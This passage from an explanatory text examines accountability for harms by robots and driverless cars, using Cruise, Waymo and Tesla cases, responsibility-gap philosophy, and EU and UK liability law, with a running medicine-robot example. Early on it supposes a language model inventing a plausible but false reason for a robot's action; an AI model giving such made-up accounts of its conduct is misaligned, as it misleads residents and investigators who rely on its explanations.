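| Lawyer or expert witness | Has anyone altered the log? | A sealed copy and a list of everyone who opened it |

When a resident asks the robot why it did something, the robot should base its spoken answer on the log. If a language model made up a plausible reason instead, the resident would be satisfied but misled.

### Recording inside a home

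The robot would record four deliveries a day in each home, or 1,460 a year. Together, these records would reveal when the resident sleeps, who visits her and how her speech and health are changing. Her insurer or a quarrelling relative might want this information, and her visitors have not agreed to be recorded. But if the company records nothing, it cannot find out why she missed her heart tablet.

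The company can reduce the conflict by treating written entries and raw recordings differently. The entries in the table above are sensitive but reveal much less than video, so the company could keep them for two years. It could overwrite sound and pictures after seven days unless someone reports a problem. One day would be too short, because the effects of a wrong dose may take longer to appear. The company could also require two people to open a recording, one of them from outside the engineering team, and give the resident a list of who opened it and why.

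Some evidence would still be lost. If a daughter notices only after three weeks that her mother has been missing doses, the company will have its software's interpretation of what the mother said but not the recording. After hearing about this risk, the resident should be able to choose whether the company keeps recordings for a longer or shorter period.

### How an independent investigation works

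Safety investigators try to prevent further accidents and leave it to the courts to decide who is responsible. They secure the machine and its log before anyone restarts or updates it. They interview witnesses separately, place the testimony and log entries on one timeline, and test possible explanations by replaying the recorded input. They then publish the cause and their recommendations. The company may correct factual errors but should not be able to edit the conclusions.

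RoboTIPS, a five-year research programme on responsible robots, has practised investigating robot accidents by staging them. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) announced three staged accidents, involving an assisted-living robot, a toy or educational robot and an autonomous vehicle. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes another in the series, in which volunteers acted out an accident while one of them wore a powered upper-body exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, then compared their testimony with data from an ethical black box to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

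Mock investigations with volunteers can expose gaps in a log or an interview plan without hurting anyone. They are weaker evidence of how people behave in real investigations, because the volunteers have nothing to lose. A real witness may fear dismissal, and a manufacturer may be slow to hand over the log.

The NTSB's investigations on American roads provide a working model. The companies involved can join an investigation as parties and contribute their technical knowledge, while the NTSB determines the probable cause. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) points out that the NTSB cannot force anyone to change a product, but that companies usually adopt its recommendations. Few countries have a comparable body for robots in homes, so the home-care company should appoint an outside investigator before the first delivery and require the manufacturer,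 in the purchase contract, to provide the logs.

### Cruise's incomplete account

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise said the car had classified the collision as a side impact.

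Pulling over was part of the car's fallback behaviour. It suits many collisions but is dangerous when someone may be under the wheels.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how the company had dealt with regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities regulator. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They found that managers had spent the night trying to correct news stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision. The managers had a 14-second video of the other car hitting the woman, and staff showed journalists a slowed-down version that ended before the Cruise car dragged her. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted a statement saying that the Cruise car had stopped immediately after the impact, without knowing that this was false.

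A complete 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when it had finished processing all the other data from the car. An engineer had already told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45. More than 100 employees had received the information before the company briefed regulators later that day.

In those briefings, Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections interrupted it in several meetings. Nobody pointed out the dragging to the federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), or to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Two employees recalled that someone told the DMV the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". Even an official who knew that term could not have inferred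 from it that the car had dragged a woman along the street.

DMV officials said they had not seen the dragging, and on 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Nine cameras had recorded the crash, but Cruise had no reliable record of what it showed the DMV the next day. The lawyers thought the company had probably played the full video, but they could not prove it because an internal forensic review could not determine which version the DMV saw.

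Other evidence was missing too. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos. He was told to bring in his phone instead of uploading the files to the usual chat channel, and he believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. More than 100 employees then opened the database that held the files, but the company could not tell who had viewed the photographs that revealed the car's movement. A record of access to each file would have protected her privacy better and helped to establish who knew about the dragging. Several possible witnesses also declined interviews or did not respond after Cruise laid them off.

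Quinn Emanuel criticised the company's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators but found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators' officials. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The written report due within a day of the crash had to describe what happened after the impact, but Cruise left out the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the omission in the report it filed ten days after the crash.

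Cruise's later admission is stronger evidence about the written report than its lawyers' earlier conclusion. Its staff's intentions in the meetings are less certain. The company agreed to pay $500,000 and to report on its safety compliance for three years. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

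If a medicine robot seriously harms someone, the company's report should open by stating the worst known facts in plain words, then list what is still unknown. The company should keep an exact copy of everything it shows to officials.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus, and drove past while the stop arm was still out and children might be crossing. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

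| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an evaluation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release an urgent correction |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin after a remote agent's wrong answer |
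| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 9 November | NHTSA announces a review of whether the correction was adequate |

In this recall, Waymo updated the software in cars it owned, without anyone having to bring them to a garage, and filed the paperwork after it had finished. The software had given clearing a bus's path priority over waiting for the bus, and the update corrected this. The last car received the update 56 days after the first known case, and in that time Waymo's cars received 12 citations for the fault. The company was not aware of any collisions.

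The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that Waymo refused the district's request. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the district had documented 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall.

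The January case happened differently from those in the recall report. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how the empty car stopped for the bus and asked remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove on. The new software may have worked as intended, since the car stopped and asked for help, but this correction did not protect the children from a wrong answer. The investigators could trace the error because they knew the exact wording of the question and the reply.

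*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reported that in November 2026 NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. This could be true even if the rate of incidents dropped, because the period before the update lasted only eight weeks and the period after it was longer. Waymo reports no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but schools close for part of the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

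The recall did not end the violations, and it is still unknown whether it reduced their rate. To find out, NHTSA would need to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after the update, and how many violations occurred in each period. The NTSB's investigation is expected to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean it ends in early 2027.

Waymo's chief safety officer says its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year in Austin. On 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus. The comparison with human drivers is incomplete because Austin has far more ordinary cars than Waymos. It is also a weak reason to accept a known fault that one software release can spread to a whole fleet in weeks.

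### Duties to report incidents

*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), an NHTSA file, records that the agency opened its evaluation because of media reports. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, and that a mandatory crash report prompted an evaluation five days later. The federal reporting order covers only crashes, so it does not apply when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The agency can therefore learn quickly about a minor injury but has to rely on journalists, schools and the police to learn about a dangerous near miss.

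Other robots come under older and more scattered rules, which depend on where the robot works and who gets hurt. In broad terms:

| Machine | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car, United States | A crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days |
| Consumer robot, United States | A defect that could create a substantial product hazard | 24 hours |
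| Robot in a workplace, United States | A worker's death; a worker's hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours; 24 hours |
| Robot that counts as a medical device, European Union | A serious incident; a death | 15 days; 10 days |

The short deadlines are less demanding than they appear. The 24-hour deadline for a consumer robot starts only when the company has information that reasonably suggests such a hazard, which may take months if the company keeps poor records. Most of these rules also apply only when someone is injured, so a missed heart tablet that does no harm would probably go unreported. The home-care company should set itself a stricter rule and report every missed urgent dose to the manufacturer within a day, because other customers' robots may have the same fault.

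### When to pause, restrict or withdraw

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman asks what criteria a company should use for suspending service when its software is known to be breaking road rules. He notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars. The possibility that passengers would switch to cars with human drivers, who crash more often, is a weak argument against stopping all robotaxis for a few hours on school days.

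A restriction narrows the operating domain while the rest of the service keeps running. After some Waymo cars drove into standing water on faster roads, the company had tightened their weather limits and updated their maps by 20 April 2026. NHTSA lists both changes as interim measures, and Waymo was still working on a permanent correction. After cars entered closed construction zones, the company stopped freeway driving in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to freeways in July.

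Three Waymo cars entered another closed zone on 5 November, near Burlingame, California, and the next day one tried to pass police cars holding back traffic, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. Its cars could still use ordinary streets, whereas Cruise lost its whole driverless permit. The difference is reasonable, because Waymo's failures occurred on an identifiable type of road, while the DMV could no longer trust Cruise's account of its own accident.

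The home-care company could adopt similar rules before its first delivery:

| Response | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Pause the function in every home | Serious harm, or a near miss that could have caused it, with no known cause; a failure that returns after a correction; a missing log |
| Restrict the robot | Failures that occur only in conditions the company can exclude, such as homes with two residents |
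| Withdraw the robot | No restriction removes the danger; a second correction fails; the manufacturer withholds evidence |

A company can pause its medicine-delivery robots only if somebody else can bring the medicine. If a carer needs 15 minutes for each of the fleet's 800 daily doses, replacing all the robots takes 200 hours of work a day, or 25 carers on eight-hour shifts. A company without those carers will be tempted to keep faulty robots running. The company should arrange cover in advance and give the authority to order a pause to someone whose pay does not depend on completed deliveries.

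Restarting also requires evidence. Suppose the robots miss 2% of refusals and the manufacturer sends an update. The fleet hears about 40 refusals a day, so even if the update changed nothing, there would be a 45% chance (0.98 to the power 40) of a day without a missed refusal. To show with 95% confidence that the robots now miss fewer than one refusal in 500, the company needs 1,500 refusals without a miss, which takes the whole fleet 38 days. With the residents' consent, the manufacturer could first spend an afternoon testing the new software on stored recordings of earlier refusals. This could keep a bad update out of people's homes, but the company would still need to check the robots during those 38 days if the update passed.

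## Deciding who answers for harm

Suppose the resident in the log developed an irregular heartbeat the night she missed her tablet, and spent nine days in hospital. She had refused the tablet because of a misunderstanding that the nurse could have cleared up if told in time. The company can correct the software without deciding who was at fault, but the daughter wants to know who is to blame and the family wants compensation. The company may be liable, meaning that the law makes it pay, even if nobody in it deserves blame. Some philosophers think that when a machine learns, there may be nobody to blame at all.

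### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm caused by a machine for which no person seems fairly answerable. The term comes from Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict its behaviour well enough to have that control.
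3. When such a machine does harm, there are therefore cases in which nobody is responsible.

Matthias starts with ordinary products. An operating manual describes how a machine will behave, and so transfers control of it from the manufacturer to the operator. People who use a candle properly and still burn down their house are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that.

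Matthias thinks this division stops working when a machine changes its own behaviour after the sale. He imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has altered its own settings since leaving the factory, and the building's owner never chose those settings either. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society has to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

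Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, the programmers can reply that they built it to make choices they could not foresee. The commander ordered its use but did not choose that target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody is responsible for such deaths, and concludes that using these weapons is wrong.

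### Testing the three steps

The first step is plausible, but it leaves open what a person has to know. A manager who releases a machine knowing that nobody can predict it has made an informed decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is fair to blame such a manager for a crash, because she could and should have known better. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate matter, but the manufacturer's responsibility may be all that an injured person needs to establish.

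The second step is true of single events but often fails when there are many of them. The care manager cannot tell which refusal the medicine robot will miss next, but she knows that it misses about two in a hundred. At 40 refusals a day, that is about 290 a year, so she cannot claim that any one of them surprised her. Similarly, in Matthias's own example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer, the designers could not foresee each diagnosis, but they deliberately made the program raise more false alarms so that it would miss fewer cancers. Many models also stop learning before they go on sale. The step is strongest for failures that nobody thought to test for, such as when a robot that works in thousands of flats mistakes a reflection in a wardrobe mirror for the resident.

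The argument is weakest at its third step, which moves from "no single person" to "nobody". Several people can share responsibility for a harm that none of them caused alone. Philosophers call the difficulty of dividing that responsibility "the problem of many hands", and it is much older than AI. Responsibility can also belong to an organisation. No employee of the home-care company knew everything that led to the missed tablet, but the company chose how many supervisors to hire, made money from the service, and employed everyone who knew some of it. It can apologise, pay and change its procedures. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci repeat a common objection, that such bodies have "no soul to blame and no body to kick". That limits what blaming a company can achieve, but the company can still be made to pay.

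A person could also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility. Someone of high enough standing agrees to answer for whatever the machine does, even if they have no other causal link to it. Government ministers do something similar when they resign over the mistakes of officials they have never met. Whoever accepts has a strong reason to ask difficult questions before agreeing. But the company could also end up paying someone just to take the blame, so it should accept a signature only from someone with the power to stop the launch.

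Finally, some gaps may be harmless. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that robots are no different from bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everybody took reasonable care. We accept this as long as the risk is as low as technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* is similarly optimistic, and challenges pessimists to explain when the gaps occur and why they matter.

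Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but doubt that Simpson and Müller have a fair way to identify them. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but its meaning for learning machines is disputed. If engineers alone set the acceptable failure rate, they may honestly conclude that nobody is to blame for an accident when the public would disagree. In medicine, courts have become less willing to let professional opinion alone define negligence. This is a good reason to let residents and regulators help set that rate, though it does not show that every harm needs a culprit. If the tablet had been late because of a fault that no reasonable test could have found, the family would be owed an explanation and probably money, but nobody should be punished.

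*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Roughly, a company without logs may be unable to find out who was responsible, which is an epistemic gap. A company whose supervisors cannot hear the resident has a control misalignment, because it has put control in the wrong place, and better logs would not fix that.

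### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the problem further, distinguishing four forms of responsibility, each of which can be missing when the others are present. The right-hand column adds invented details to the case of the missed tablet.

| Gap | What is missing | The missed tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, because of what they intended, knew or controlled | The engineer assumed that supervisors could hear the room; the manager assumed that testers had checked this; the supervisor gave a reasonable answer to the question on the screen |
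| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to the people affected | Until an investigator reads the log, nobody can tell the daughter why her mother's words never reached a person |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify a public decision and face the consequences | The town council pays for the service but has no idea how the robots handle refusals |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job, and are able and willing to do it | Nobody had the task of checking what the robot's questions left out |

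The public accountability gap arises only when a public body uses the machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how discretion in public agencies has shifted from case workers, whom a citizen could meet, to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. Some American states used automated systems to allocate welfare benefits, and their contractors could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes. A council that buys the medicine service should therefore make access to the logs a condition of the contract.

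Active responsibility concerns future conduct, and people can fail to meet it in two ways. Some do not recognise their duty, such as a manager who believes that her product's effects on privacy are not her concern. Others know their duty but lack the training or strength to act on it, such as a soldier whose superiors press him to misuse a weapon. At the home-care company, a written job description would help staff recognise their duties, but an engineer who is afraid to delay a launch needs protection from the sales department.

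Closing one gap can leave the others open. A good log helps the company explain what happened, but it doesn't make anyone blameworthy. An insurance payment compensates the resident, but the robot may keep asking badly designed questions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "solutionism" to expect explainable software or new liability rules to settle everything. Lawsuits are a particularly incomplete safeguard because they usually start only after provable harm. The robots could miss 290 refusals a year without injuring anyone, and those failures would never reach a court.

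### The moral crumple zone

Where responsibility is unclear, people may also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash. The nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technical system.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it look closed. The operators reduced the emergency cooling, and early accounts blamed human error. The Tempe safety driver, the only person charged over that crash, is a less clear-cut case because she broke an explicit rule.

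The supervisor who answered "Yes" at 20:05 could easily be treated the same way. An investigator can guard against this by asking what a competent replacement would have done with the same screen and few minutes. If most competent replacements would also have answered "Yes", the question was at fault.

Overseers may even blame themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 volunteers oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each volunteer watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into difficulty, and then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it rated unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the volunteer's group. In the last video every action led to a crash, and the volunteers then rated how responsible they felt.

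Volunteers with a single option felt less responsible than the other groups, and felt that they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Restricting the options made decisions more accurate, and so improved safety, only when the volunteers had no choice left and contributed almost nothing. Faas and colleagues question whether a company should have to employ an overseer in that case.

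Volunteers with two or more options felt more responsible for the final crash, even though no option could have prevented it. A dishonest company could exploit this by giving supervisors two useless buttons instead of one, which is why Faas and colleagues warn against "pseudo-choices". The volunteers were novices and nobody got hurt, so the study is weak evidence of how a professional would feel after a real accident, but it is still a good reason not to treat a supervisor's sense of guilt as evidence of fault.

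### Negligence, defects and warnings

Courts have to decide cases even when philosophers disagree about blame. An injured person can usually argue that somebody was careless, that a product was defective, or that its maker failed to warn of a danger.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and thereby causing harm. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested, as a rough test, that it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose sending supervisors a recording of what the resident said would cost the robot's manufacturer €30,000 a year. If the omission leads to one serious injury every four years, at €400,000 each, the expected harm is €100,000 a year, and the manufacturer should have paid for the recordings. The calculation assumes that the manufacturer knew of the danger or should have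 known, which is hard to prove from outside the company.

Claims about defective products concern the product itself, so the claimant need not prove that anyone was careless. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes the two tests Florida courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Under both tests, courts judge the product by the knowledge available when it was made.

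A manufacturer can also be liable for not warning of a danger, unless the danger is obvious. The medicine robot's manual could have warned that the robot leaves out what the resident says when it sends the supervisor a question. This would have given the care company a chance to object, but it would have done little for the resident, who never saw the manual.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A crash in Florida shows how a jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, through Key Largo. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

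The victims' side argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that the car should have had three further safeguards: geofencing to stop drivers using Autopilot on such roads, a camera to check that they were watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report based on the car news site Electrek, gives Tesla's share of the compensation as about $43 million, which implies a total of about $130 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, so Tesla owed $243 million.

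Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. The award is not final, because Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and in November was still asking it to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Tesla's best point is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's driver assistance. The Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, adds that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects outside the lane can cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. Industry custom matters more for what consumers expected than for the risk-utility test, since a reasonable alternative design may exist before anyone sells it. In 2017, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers, including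 Tesla, restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. The victims' lawyers also say that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026).

The punitive damages are more vulnerable than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supports Tesla, opposes them in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. That objection alone is weak, because a company can deserve punishment for its own part in a crash. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia make a stronger argument, that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court applied that limit and upheld the rest of the verdict, Tesla would owe about $172 million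 in total.

Tesla's supporters warn that such verdicts discourage innovation, because a carmaker that adds one safety feature may have to pay for leaving out others. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). One verdict cannot settle that argument, but it does show that the person in the driver's seat need not bear all the blame, even when plainly careless.

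### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the British Parliament tried to divide responsibility for crashes before they happen, rather than leaving it to a jury years later. A company that wants approval for a self-driving feature has to become an "authorised self-driving entity", which answers for how the car drives while the feature is on. The car has to drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human.

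The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors generally cannot charge this person with speeding or running a red light if the car did it while driving itself. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as insuring the car, and must take over when the car signals them to with enough warning. For trips without such a person, a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties. Companies that hide or falsify safety information commit a crime. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer compensates victims first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

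The Act removes the moral crumple zone while the car is driving itself. The difficult cases will come at the handover, when a person who was legally free to look away becomes the driver again. The Act would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot only assisted him and he remained the driver. It also covers only road vehicles. Britain is considering broader changes for other machines. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products. The Commission's final report is due in late 2027.

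### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union has already made that change in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Older products stay under a directive from 1985, so identical robots may come under different rules.

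Software counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or separately, although non-commercial open-source software is exempt. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose later, but not if it comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. Matthias's lift manufacturer could therefore no longer defend itself by arguing that the lift had changed since it left the factory.

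The rules on evidence may help victims even more. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once they show that their claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

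The resident's family could use the directive as follows, assuming that the company bought its robots in 2027.

| Issue | Rule | The missed tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The product is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given the needs of its intended users | Frail residents can expect a possible refusal of an urgent medicine to reach a nurse |
| Evidence | The defendant has to disclose relevant evidence it holds | The log entry for 20:01 |
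| Cause | The court presumes a link if the harm is typical of the defect | An irregular heartbeat after a missed heart tablet |
| The supervisor's answer | Another person's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability towards the victim | The manufacturer cannot point to the "Yes" at 20:05 |
| The resident's refusal | The victim's own fault can reduce the payment | Refusing medicine is her right, so a court would probably not call it a fault |

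The manufacturer might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is hard to believe, because the log shows that the software had rated a refusal as 38% likely. A better argument would be that the resident might also have refused when the nurse phoned, in which case the defect would have made no difference.

The family may still not get the log, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has, and the log may belong to the home-care company. That company is not liable under the directive just for running the robots, unless it has substantially modified them. The family could sue it for negligence under national law, for example if it had employed too few supervisors, but would get less help with the evidence. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make such claims about AI easier but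 withdrew it in 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

The directive also provides compensation only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property. If the robot overrode the resident's refusal but she came to no harm, she would have no claim under the directive.

Each member state has to turn the directive into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and ten others had published drafts, which differed somewhat, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Until a country passes its own law, its residents normally cannot rely on the directive against a private manufacturer, so the family's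 lawyer should first check whether their country has passed one.

### Should a robot be a legal person?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Such a robot could own money, carry insurance and be sued.

Supporters can point out that legal personhood has never required a mind. Companies are legal persons, and lawyers created that status because it was useful. If a machine were a legal person, a victim would have a single defendant and would not need to work out whether an engineer, a supplier or a supervisor had made the mistake. This is most attractive for machines that many firms build, train and update together, since each firm can blame the others.

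The main objection to making a robot a legal person is that it has no money except what people give it. Suppose the manufacturer gives each of the 200 medicine robots €5,000. If one of them causes an injury costing €300,000, the victim receives less than 2% of that, and the manufacturer may claim that the robot owes the rest. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use robots this way to shield themselves from liability. Pooling the robots' money would create a €1 million fund that could pay for three such injuries, but a pooled fund is insurance, which a legislature can require without making the robot a person.

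A lawsuit wouldn't teach the robot anything either. Companies take care to avoid damages because the people who run them would lose money, reputation or their jobs, and the medicine robot has none of these. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the assumption that no machine could be a fitting subject of punishment, but its argument concerns sophisticated military robots. Punishing a machine that carries tablets on a timetable would amount to repairing it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that personhood for robots could distract people from preventing harm.

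The European Parliament changed its position in 2020, declaring that AI systems did not need legal personality. That is the better view of today's robots. The question would be different if a machine had interests of its own, because personhood would then also protect the machine. In the case of the medicine robot, the family needs a manufacturer that can pay, an insurer that covers the manufacturer, and a log that neither of them can alter.
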